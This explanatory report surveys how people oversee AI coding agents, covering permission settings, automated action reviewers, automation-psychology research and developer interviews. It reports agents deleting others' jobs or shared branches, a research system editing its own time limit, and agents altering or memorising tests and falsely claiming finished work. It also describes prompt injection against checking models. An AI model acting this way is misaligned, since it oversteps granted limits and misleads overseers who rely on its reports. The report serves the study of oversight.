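# How people oversee and coordinate with autonomous AI agents in practice

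## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, towards a goal that a person has set. A chatbot, by contrast, only produces an answer and leaves any action to its user. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models as agents. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but anyone can check whether a system meets this one by looking at its tools.

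Oversight is the work of directing, watching, checking and correcting an agent to prevent, notice or repair its failures. The overseer is whoever does that work, whether or not it is their official role, and is usually the person who typed the request. A builder is a company that makes agents, and a deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to use. Programmers adopted agents early and in large numbers, and two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, appear throughout the research.

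### From goal to plan to action

The user states a goal in ordinary language. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and the software around the model carries out those steps with tools. Each result goes back to the model, which may then change the plan. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. During planning, the model can misread the goal or base a sensible plan on a false assumption. During execution, it can lose track of a constraint.

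People have long handed work to machines, but Passi and Singh think it is new for users to also hand over discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. Delegation here means giving an agent a task and some freedom to decide how to do it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to a colleague. No command malfunctioned, so an overseer who checked only for error messages would have found nothing wrong. The problem was that the agent chose which job to delete, and the user probably did not know they had delegated that choice.

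### One task and the places to step in

Anthropic explains Claude Code using the example of a request to "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model picks each step in light of the last one. A turn is everything from the user's message until the agent stops, and a session is a continuous piece of work made up of turns.

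An agent asked to make sure no tests fail could repair the program or delete the failing test, because the request doesn't rule out either.

The programmer can first try to rule out the second option before the session starts, by writing standing instructions in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for a number of other agents). An instruction like "never change a test to make it pass" will probably help, but Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that agents follow long or vague ones less consistently. A programmer who needs a firm prohibition has to set a rule that the surrounding software enforces regardless of what the model produces.

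Plan review comes next. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, normally without editing the program. The user can approve the plan, send it back, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it. The user can easily delete a line such as "update the expected value in the login test" before any work depends on it.

Once the agent starts, it may issue permission prompts, each of which shows the user a command to approve or reject before the agent runs it. Most of these commands are harmless, and after enough prompts people stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

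The programmer can also choose to watch the action trace, a running record of the agent's steps that sometimes includes its written reasoning. If they see the agent open the test file when it should be working on the program, they can interrupt it. In Claude Code, the Escape key stops the agent mid-turn and cancels the command in progress. The programmer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads the message as soon as its current commands finish. Researchers who study session records distinguish interruption from pushback, which is a later message that corrects the work, rejects it or reports that it failed.

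Post hoc review comes last, after the agent has finished. The programmer compares the changed files with the old ones, tries the program, and perhaps reads the trace. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit. The snapshots do not cover databases, live websites or anything else on a remote system. Anthropic points out that the user controls changes to those through the permission settings, which apply before the agent acts.

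Passi and Singh divide oversight of AI agents into steering before a run, monitoring during it and auditing after it. They find that research and products both lean towards auditing, which is the easiest to arrange but happens after any damage is done. Interviews with software developers have yielded a list of four forms of oversight work.

### The permission settings

How many prompts the programmer sees depends on a setting. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes these for Claude Code, besides plan mode:

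| Setting | What runs without asking | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project folder | The user gets a prompt |
| Auto mode | Most reading, and edits inside the project folder | A second AI model allows or blocks most of it |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual would allow, plus actions the user approved in advance | The software refuses |
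| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few drastic commands, such as deleting the home folder, still bring up a prompt or a refusal |

Full auto-approve generally means that the agent acts without asking for permission. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or denies the agent's permission requests in place of the user.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates Codex's sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically access, from its approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. By default, Codex edits freely inside the project folder, has no network access, and asks before going beyond either limit. The separation matters because an approval prompt protects users only if someone reads it, while the sandbox protects them even when they aren't paying attention.

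Anthropic's check works in stages. The user's own rules allow or block some actions immediately, and most reading and ordinary edits inside the project go through. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. Anthropic's engineers removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checking model to approve an action. They removed the tool output because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. When the checking model blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

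OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The user therefore answers three questions instead of 720 approval prompts. The proportions vary with the project and configuration, but they show how far this setting removes the person from individual decisions.

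Anthropic justifies its check by citing approval fatigue, in which users accept nearly all the prompts and over time stop paying close attention to them. Trębacz and colleagues also mention fatigue, and add that some users lack the expertise to judge a command. They note that frustrated users avoid the prompts by switching to full access or writing rules that let too much through. The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He worries more about prompt injection than about an agent's own mistakes.

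The automated check also misses some dangerous actions. When Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, it let through 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code), and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues likewise caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

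That announcement also changes how to interpret earlier research. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode. By November the company had extended this to interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations using its configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic's February study describes a product that required users to approve actions unless they chose otherwise. Users who run Claude Code without approval prompts now may simply have kept the default, whereas in January they would have had to choose that setting.

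### Four conditions for effective oversight

Anthropic's February study argues that effective oversight does not require approving every action, only "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Passi and Singh would agree that users need not approve everything, since they write that agents would lose much of their practical value if users had to review every action. But they think builders too casually assume that users will be able to intervene when it matters. They name four conditions: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The fourth depends on the other three, because even a user with a pause button has to be able to tell when to press it.

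Trębacz and colleagues examined the settings of OpenAI staff and found that a sizable minority had told Codex to run any command beginning with the word "python" without asking. Python is a programming language, so such a command can do more or less anything a program can do. At least some of these staff didn't know this and thought they were making an exception for something routine. Others surely knew and just wanted to stop the prompts.

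Observation can fail even when the record is complete. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to answer a trivia question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which few people would read to check an answer naming two cities.

Their example for control is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The team had set a time limit on experiments in code that the system could try to edit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

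Another of Anthropic's examples shows why the timing of oversight matters. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A review afterwards would have shown exactly what happened, but Claude Code's snapshots would not have restored the branches.

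Passi and Singh think builders favour intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. This is plausible, and two large builders have now moved to automate the confirmation step, which suggests that the button provided little oversight by itself. The four conditions are a framework based on earlier literature and fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They help to diagnose a failure but do not specify how much knowledge or observation is enough.

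### What the guidance assumes, and what evidence exists

Official guidance relies heavily on human oversight. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, from the regulator IMDA, advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand (listed by TechInformed) issued joint guidance that also recommends keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight for some systems.

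All of this assumes that the person overseeing an agent is able to supervise it. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked reliably so far. The framework recommends that organisations regularly audit their human oversight. An auditor would need to know what overseers of agents normally do, what they let pass and how often they catch a failure. Substantial empirical work on those questions began only in 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that "surprisingly little" was known about how people use agents in the real world.

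Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. Research on older automation is deep and careful, but it concerns machines that did a few fixed things. Interviews record what people believe they do, which may differ from what they do. Fieldwork can reveal the difference, but it covers only a handful of people in one or two places. Session records cover enormous numbers of users, but they don't show whether someone who clicked "approve" had read the prompt. Surveys reach beyond programmers but rely on self-report, and respondents may not mean the same thing by "agent". In experiments, researchers can plant a known error and count who finds it, but the participants usually have no stake in the work. Incident reports describe failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and they don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Studies of organisations show who is formally responsible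 for an agent more readily than who was monitoring it.

The evidence in all these categories has two further biases. Most of it concerns programming, where users can often undo mistakes and tests can expose them. The largest collections of session records also belong to the companies that sell the agents.

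## What studies of older automation found

Since about 1950, researchers have studied people who supervise machines, mostly in aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. These operators watched equipment that nearly always worked and had to step in when it failed. Supervising an AI agent is a similar job, and writers on agents often cite this older work. It explains a good deal, but the evidence for some of its best-known findings is weaker than commonly believed.

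### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Researchers mostly cite the report for its scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes every decision, and at level 10 the computer chooses an action, carries it out and may never report it. The middle levels matter most for agents. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did.

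A permission prompt in Claude Code corresponds to level 5. A programmer who turns off the prompts and reads the changed files afterwards works at about level 7. But a session rarely stays at one level, since the same agent may read files freely, ask before installing a program, and report a dozen edits only at the end.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written a ranked set of automation levels into their policies. Several dropped the levels after some experience with them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in any combination, and the combinations don't form a ranking from less to more automated. Codex users can combine its sandbox and approval settings just as freely.

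Later researchers also sorted automation by the stage of work it takes over. A hospital system might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. An AI agent usually handles all four stages.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. They automate the parts they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. The operator also loses the routine work that used to provide practice for handling those situations.

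An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge worried that after years of watching an automated process, experienced operators would control it more like novices, yet would have to take over when the plant was already malfunctioning. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

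She also noticed that manual operators often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an automated plant in an emergency has no time for that and must act on very little information. A programmer who returns after an hour to an agent's permission prompt is in a similar position, but usually has time to catch up because the agent waits for an answer.

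Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to hopeless. She cited vigilance studies in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

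Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. An AI agent that edits a failing test to make it pass has a similar effect, because it removes the signal that would have alerted the programmer.

Bainbridge's remedies included alarms, regular practice at manual control or on a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. She wrote that if a person must check the computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically inefficient. It would be hard to persuade people to accept this constraint on AI agents, which they use partly for their speed.

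The paper argues from other people's studies and some anecdotes. At one plant, for example, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The paper has lasted because its logic is hard to refute. If automation removes the easy cases, the person gets less practice and is left with the harder ones.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument directly to agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper, and its claim about fading skill depends on experiments with AI users that need to be weighed separately. They also describe a complication that Bainbridge's operators did not face, which is that an agent's user is trying to get their own work done while also approving actions, judging whether those actions are safe and checking the results.

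### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced the first experimental evidence that people miss failures because automation has been handling the work. Their 40 participants used a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

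In one experiment, an automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either low or high. For others, its performance alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the routine's consistency, which differs slightly from the common interpretation that better automation makes people less careful.

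When the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring, participants detected failures very efficiently whichever routine they had. This result is more hopeful than Bainbridge's account of monitoring, though the sessions lasted only half an hour. It suggests that complacency comes largely from how people divide their attention. They stop watching the part that seems to work without them because another task needs their attention. This is a concern for agents, since much of the appeal of an agent is that the user can do something else while it runs.

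The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency occurs in both novices and experts, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. It also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which leads people to overlook problems that an imperfect decision aid fails to flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. This bias affected teams as well as individuals.

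### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that the more of a job automation takes over, the worse people cope when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote.

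The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured very different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by how much was automated and by how people scored. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Tau runs from +1, where every step up in automation goes with a higher score, to −1, where every step up goes with a lower one.

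| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results and probably less effort during normal operation, but with worse results after a breakdown. The figures for awareness and workload are of borderline statistical significance. The table also uses rankings, so it doesn't show how much worse people performed.

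The pattern looked strongest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, a stage that AI agents are well past. In six experiments that spanned this change, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by members of the same team, so it is weak support for a general rule about design.

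Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show no consistent pattern. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their own test, in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with different amounts of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and they did not show the expected decline in handling failures.

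Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in the experiment was a plant valve that did not close, not a fault in the automation being studied. The researchers had varied the automation in a system that guided the crews through procedures, and that system kept working throughout. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show what happens when the aid itself goes wrong. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, and that it measured whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. When the crews rated how far out of the loop they felt, their answers did follow the predicted pattern.

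The objection about the valve seems decisive for that experiment, but the meta-analysis still depends on students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces. When an agent deletes the wrong files, the automation itself has failed, a situation the nuclear experiment left out. If the lumberjack effect is real, it is likely to occur with agents, but its size among people doing their own jobs is unknown.

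### People miss what they rarely see

Even an overseer who looks at every action may miss problems that are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people searching for something in a picture miss it far more often when it seldom appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in such experiments have risen from 10% to as high as 30 or 40% when researchers changed only how often the target appeared.

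Most of this comes from a change in how much evidence people want before they answer "yes". Researchers separate that threshold from eyesight with two quantities. If H is the share of targets a person catches, F is the share of harmless images they wrongly flag, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

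Suppose someone misses 10% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless images. Their d′ is about 2.6 and their c is zero. If targets become rare and they start to miss 35% of them while wrongly flagging only 1.5% of harmless images, their d′ is still about 2.6, so they can tell the images apart as well as before. But their c has risen to about 0.9, which means they need much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

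Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security officers missed rare items much as novices do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

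Dangerous actions by agents are also rare. In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer refused just under 1% of the actions it reviewed. A person answering the same prompts would have been looking for something about as rare as cancer in screening mammograms.

In several of the experiments Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. People seem to learn to expect nothing after a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. In some tasks where people classified items one at a time without feedback, they became more willing to put items in the rare category. An agent's user gets distorted feedback, because a harmful approval with no visible consequences looks the same as a harmless one. This probably makes users more likely to approve, though the search experiments did not test it.

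People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that scattering known targets through the task, again with feedback, reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often people had practised on that target and transferred poorly to other targets.

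A company could try the same thing by planting fake dangerous actions among its permission prompts. Users would probably get better at catching the kinds of action the company had thought of. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so the company would need to tell users clearly, right after each planted prompt, that it was a drill.

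### Remote help for robotaxis

Driverless taxis are a present-day comparison in which the machine usually initiates contact with the person. Companies such as Waymo employ remote staff to assist their cars. A car typically sends a request for help when its software cannot determine how to proceed, for instance at a blocked lane or an unusual road closure. The remote worker looks at the camera views and answers a question or suggests a path, while the car's software continues to steer and brake.

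This arrangement avoids some of the trouble described above. Workers don't have to watch cars that are driving normally, and most requests presumably need a real answer, so workers don't have to look for one bad case among hundreds of harmless ones. The number of cars each worker can serve depends heavily on how often the cars request help.

The worker still faces the problem Bainbridge described, because they have to understand a street scene they were not watching a moment ago. The car also has to recognise that it needs help and be able to wait safely for an answer. The agent in the "cancel my job" incident met neither condition because it treated its guess as settled, so having more staff on call would not have helped that user.

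### What should carry over to AI agents

Airline pilots and nuclear operators are licensed and have years of training. Their equipment changes little from month to month, and they do a limited set of tasks whose common failures the designers have studied. But anyone with an account can supervise an AI agent, on almost any task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because builders design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. An agent can also give a misleading account of what it did, which isn't quite the same as a pressure gauge giving a wrong reading.

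The findings about attention should hold despite these differences. Complacency and the rare-target effect appear in both students and professionals, and in both aviation tasks and medical image reading. Training has done little to remove them, and there is no obvious reason why untrained users of agents would do better. They may do worse, because participants in these experiments generally knew what a malfunction or a target looked like, whereas a command that deletes the wrong branch looks like any other command to delete a branch. But programmers can take their time, run tests and undo many mistakes. The percentages measured in the laboratory therefore don't carry over to agents, even if the same effects occur.

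Bainbridge's point about operators taking over without knowing the system's current state should apply to agents almost unchanged. Her concern about manual control applies less well, because a pilot may have seconds to stabilise an aircraft, while a programmer who has stopped an agent usually has hours to work out what happened. She advised automatic shutdown where it causes little disruption, and stopping a coding agent causes very little until it has sent an email or changed a live database. After stopping the agent, the programmer needs to understand the code, but may never have built up that understanding if the agent wrote most of it.

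The advice about training is the hardest to apply. Simulators work for pilots partly because the aircraft keeps behaving like the simulator from year to year. A user who has learned where one version of an agent tends to go wrong may find that the next version makes different mistakes. These changes may not keep people alert the way variation did in the 1993 experiment, because that routine changed every ten minutes within a single session, while releases of an agent can be weeks apart, which gives people time to get used to each one.

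## Interviews with software developers

Research on older automation predicts that people will stop watching an agent that seems to manage without them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. All three authors work at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, though on separate teams. The researchers had not planned to interview so many people from one company, but developers at other firms were wary of discussing confidential work.

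The researchers chose heavy users at well-funded firms, reasoning that anything these people struggle with will be worse for others. That is plausible for the difficulty of the work but less obvious for the shortcuts people take, since a nervous beginner may check things that a daily user has stopped checking.

### Four forms of oversight work

The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. However, participants separated planning from monitoring without being prompted.

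Developers do some of the oversight before they type a request. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control, and it includes writing the standing instruction file, ruling out certain code libraries and deciding how much the agent may do alone. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset" and revised it constantly. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings unchanged.

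Several participants felt they had little control over what the agent did. The researchers think this is partly because most of them relied on prompts and neglected the instruction file. But some could not have changed much anyway. One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which model it ran on. Developers also had to set limits on the agent without knowing how it reasoned or what happened to the customer data it sent to outside companies.

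In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out an approach before the agent writes the code. Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and split the task into pieces they could test separately. When co-planning stalled, one developer wrote the central code by hand and had the agent build the rest around it. Another had learned not to leave planning to the agent, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently.

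Developers struggled to know how much to spell out when co-planning with an agent. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. He wanted the program to have a setting for the length of the stop, but an agent given that description would build the stop into the code. More detail would prevent this, but developers couldn't tell in advance when explaining a task would take more time than the agent saved. One found herself telling the agent to use Python, which any colleague would have known to do.

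Participants rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took too long. One participant had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things he hadn't asked for. A developer found that redirecting an agent didn't work, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. One developer estimated that 10% of the time, the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it sounded just as confident as when it was right.

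Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it was done. They compared the changed files with the old ones, ran tests, and sometimes asked another model to judge the result. How much they reviewed depended on what the code was for. A developer whose code fed into a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

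Review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent quite a while working out how the program was put together. Corrections added more work because an agent fixing one problem might alter something else, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

### Four shortcuts in review

Developers coped with this by checking something easier than the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four such shortcuts and inferred the assumption behind each.

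Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said that he didn't care what happened between the plan and the final result. The developer who had seen agents forget their decisions now wrote a series of detailed specifications, ending in tasks that the model could "blindly follow". This may well make forgetting rarer, but it doesn't help him notice when it happens. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which someone who read only the plan would not have known.

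Developers seem to be familiar with agents that depart from the plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) collected discussions among developers on Reddit from May to August 2026, in which people described agents that changed the criteria for success partway through or slipped in extra work. Even an agent that keeps to the plan has to guess at what the plan leaves out. Park and colleagues also observed 19 developers, one of whom said he could see those guesses only when he reviewed the result.

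The second shortcut is to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer found test results easier to read than code. Another argued that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers want.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company who review a lot of their colleagues' code. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the view people nearly always use for their mail. The team noticed the fault only after adding the fix to the shared code. Interviewees said that such changes can pass their tests because seeing the harm requires knowledge of the wider product.

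An agent can also pass the tests without doing the job. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because their programs had memorised the test inputs. Some of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants had the agent write the tests itself, which means that any misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests.

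Other developers relied on skimming the code. One looked over each function's name and inputs before submitting code, and compared the agent's changes with its description of them. For large changes, another asked the agent to diagram how data moved through the program. These checks can reveal a missing part, but they can miss a function that has a sensible name and computes the wrong answer.

An agent's account of its work is a poor standard to check the work against. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 41% of the 203 developers surveyed said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. People who skim the work also remember little of it. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), four participants answered questions about a script that an agent had just generated. None knew how many functions it had, and two could not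 correctly name the folder they had been working in. Getting the folder wrong suggests that they were paying little attention, though the sample is very small and a person can review a script properly without counting its functions. When asked why they had made no further adjustments, one participant answered "I trust Cline", referring to the agent.

The last shortcut is to trust the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well. One developer relied on the model for the details of a code library she had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line, and they "looked legit". A third gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though two models can make the same mistake.

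Reviewers told Newman and colleagues in interviews that subtly wrong changes can be a particular problem when the author doesn't know the codebase well. One reviewer would ask an author why the code did something and hear that the AI had done it and the author had left it that way. In their survey of developers at the same company, 49% said they now more often met authors who couldn't explain a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said they met them less often. When an author trusts the agent's code without checking it, the checking is left to a colleague, who may wrongly assume that the author has already done some of it.

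### Necessary adaptation or automation bias

The researchers at first disagreed about these shortcuts, which one saw as risky and another as a way of coping. They went back to the interviews to see why participants used them, and concluded that the shortcuts were "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They argue that agents will always produce more than a person can fully check, so people have to settle for supervision that is good enough. One participant said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". Most developers seem to agree, since 69% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents.

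However, Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers' trust in agents in unfamiliar areas as a sign of automation bias. The developers' reasons for not checking don't rule out this bias, because a person can have a good reason not to check and still trust the agent too much. The 1993 flight simulation suggested that being busy with other tasks causes complacency, so the same workload that makes a shortcut necessary can also make a developer complacent.

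The evidence is mixed on whether developers check more when mistakes would do more harm, as they would if their shortcuts were sensible. In a survey that followed Salerno and colleagues' interviews, 70% of respondents said they paid closer attention when the work was important or risky. But one interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing and shipping the code without reading any of it. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems were more likely than others to approve an agent's actions without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Those developers may have had other protections, and approving actions is different from reviewing code, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers check most carefully where the risks are greatest.

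Dhanorkar and colleagues are surely right that people can't read everything. That justifies taking shortcuts, but not all four equally. Relying on tests is reasonable if a person has checked that they cover what matters. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar language is much harder to defend, because the developer stops checking where they are least likely to notice a mistake. The researchers don't settle which shortcuts are worth keeping. They also expect conflict with the EU's AI Act, since engineers who work for speed may not supervise high-risk systems as closely as the law requires.

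### How closely developers watch

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same months, gives a very different impression. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. The title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting the AI and not carefully reviewing its code. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working on tasks within their own expertise.

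Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they closely followed the agent's decisions and tried out the program. Two of them refused to let the agent install extra software, and the third used a debugger to find misbehaving code. The developer who released a feature in Go had read every line of the code, though he barely knew the language. This was probably a less effective check than testing what the program did. The thirteenth developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar program.

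The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues mostly observed people reviewing changes, which Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also did. Participants in both studies gave their agents small pieces of work. Huang and colleagues' participants asked for a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and two who had plans of about 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Developers who read the changes after every couple of steps have little need to watch the agent in between.

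The methods also differed. Huang and colleagues' participants had to think aloud while researchers watched, which would make most people more careful. The survey respondents were users of AI-related projects on GitHub, so they were probably keener on agents than most developers. Even so, none of them said agents were suited to working entirely on their own.

By the summer of 2026, practice looked more varied. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then asked a wider group, recruited through professional contacts and social media, which of these approaches they used:

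| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The shares add up to far more than 100%, so many people must combine approaches or switch between them. The 69.2% doesn't show that developers now watch agents more closely than in 2025, because the two groups differ and someone who stopped an agent once could choose the same answer as someone who does it daily. Session records are a better source on how often people interrupt or push back.

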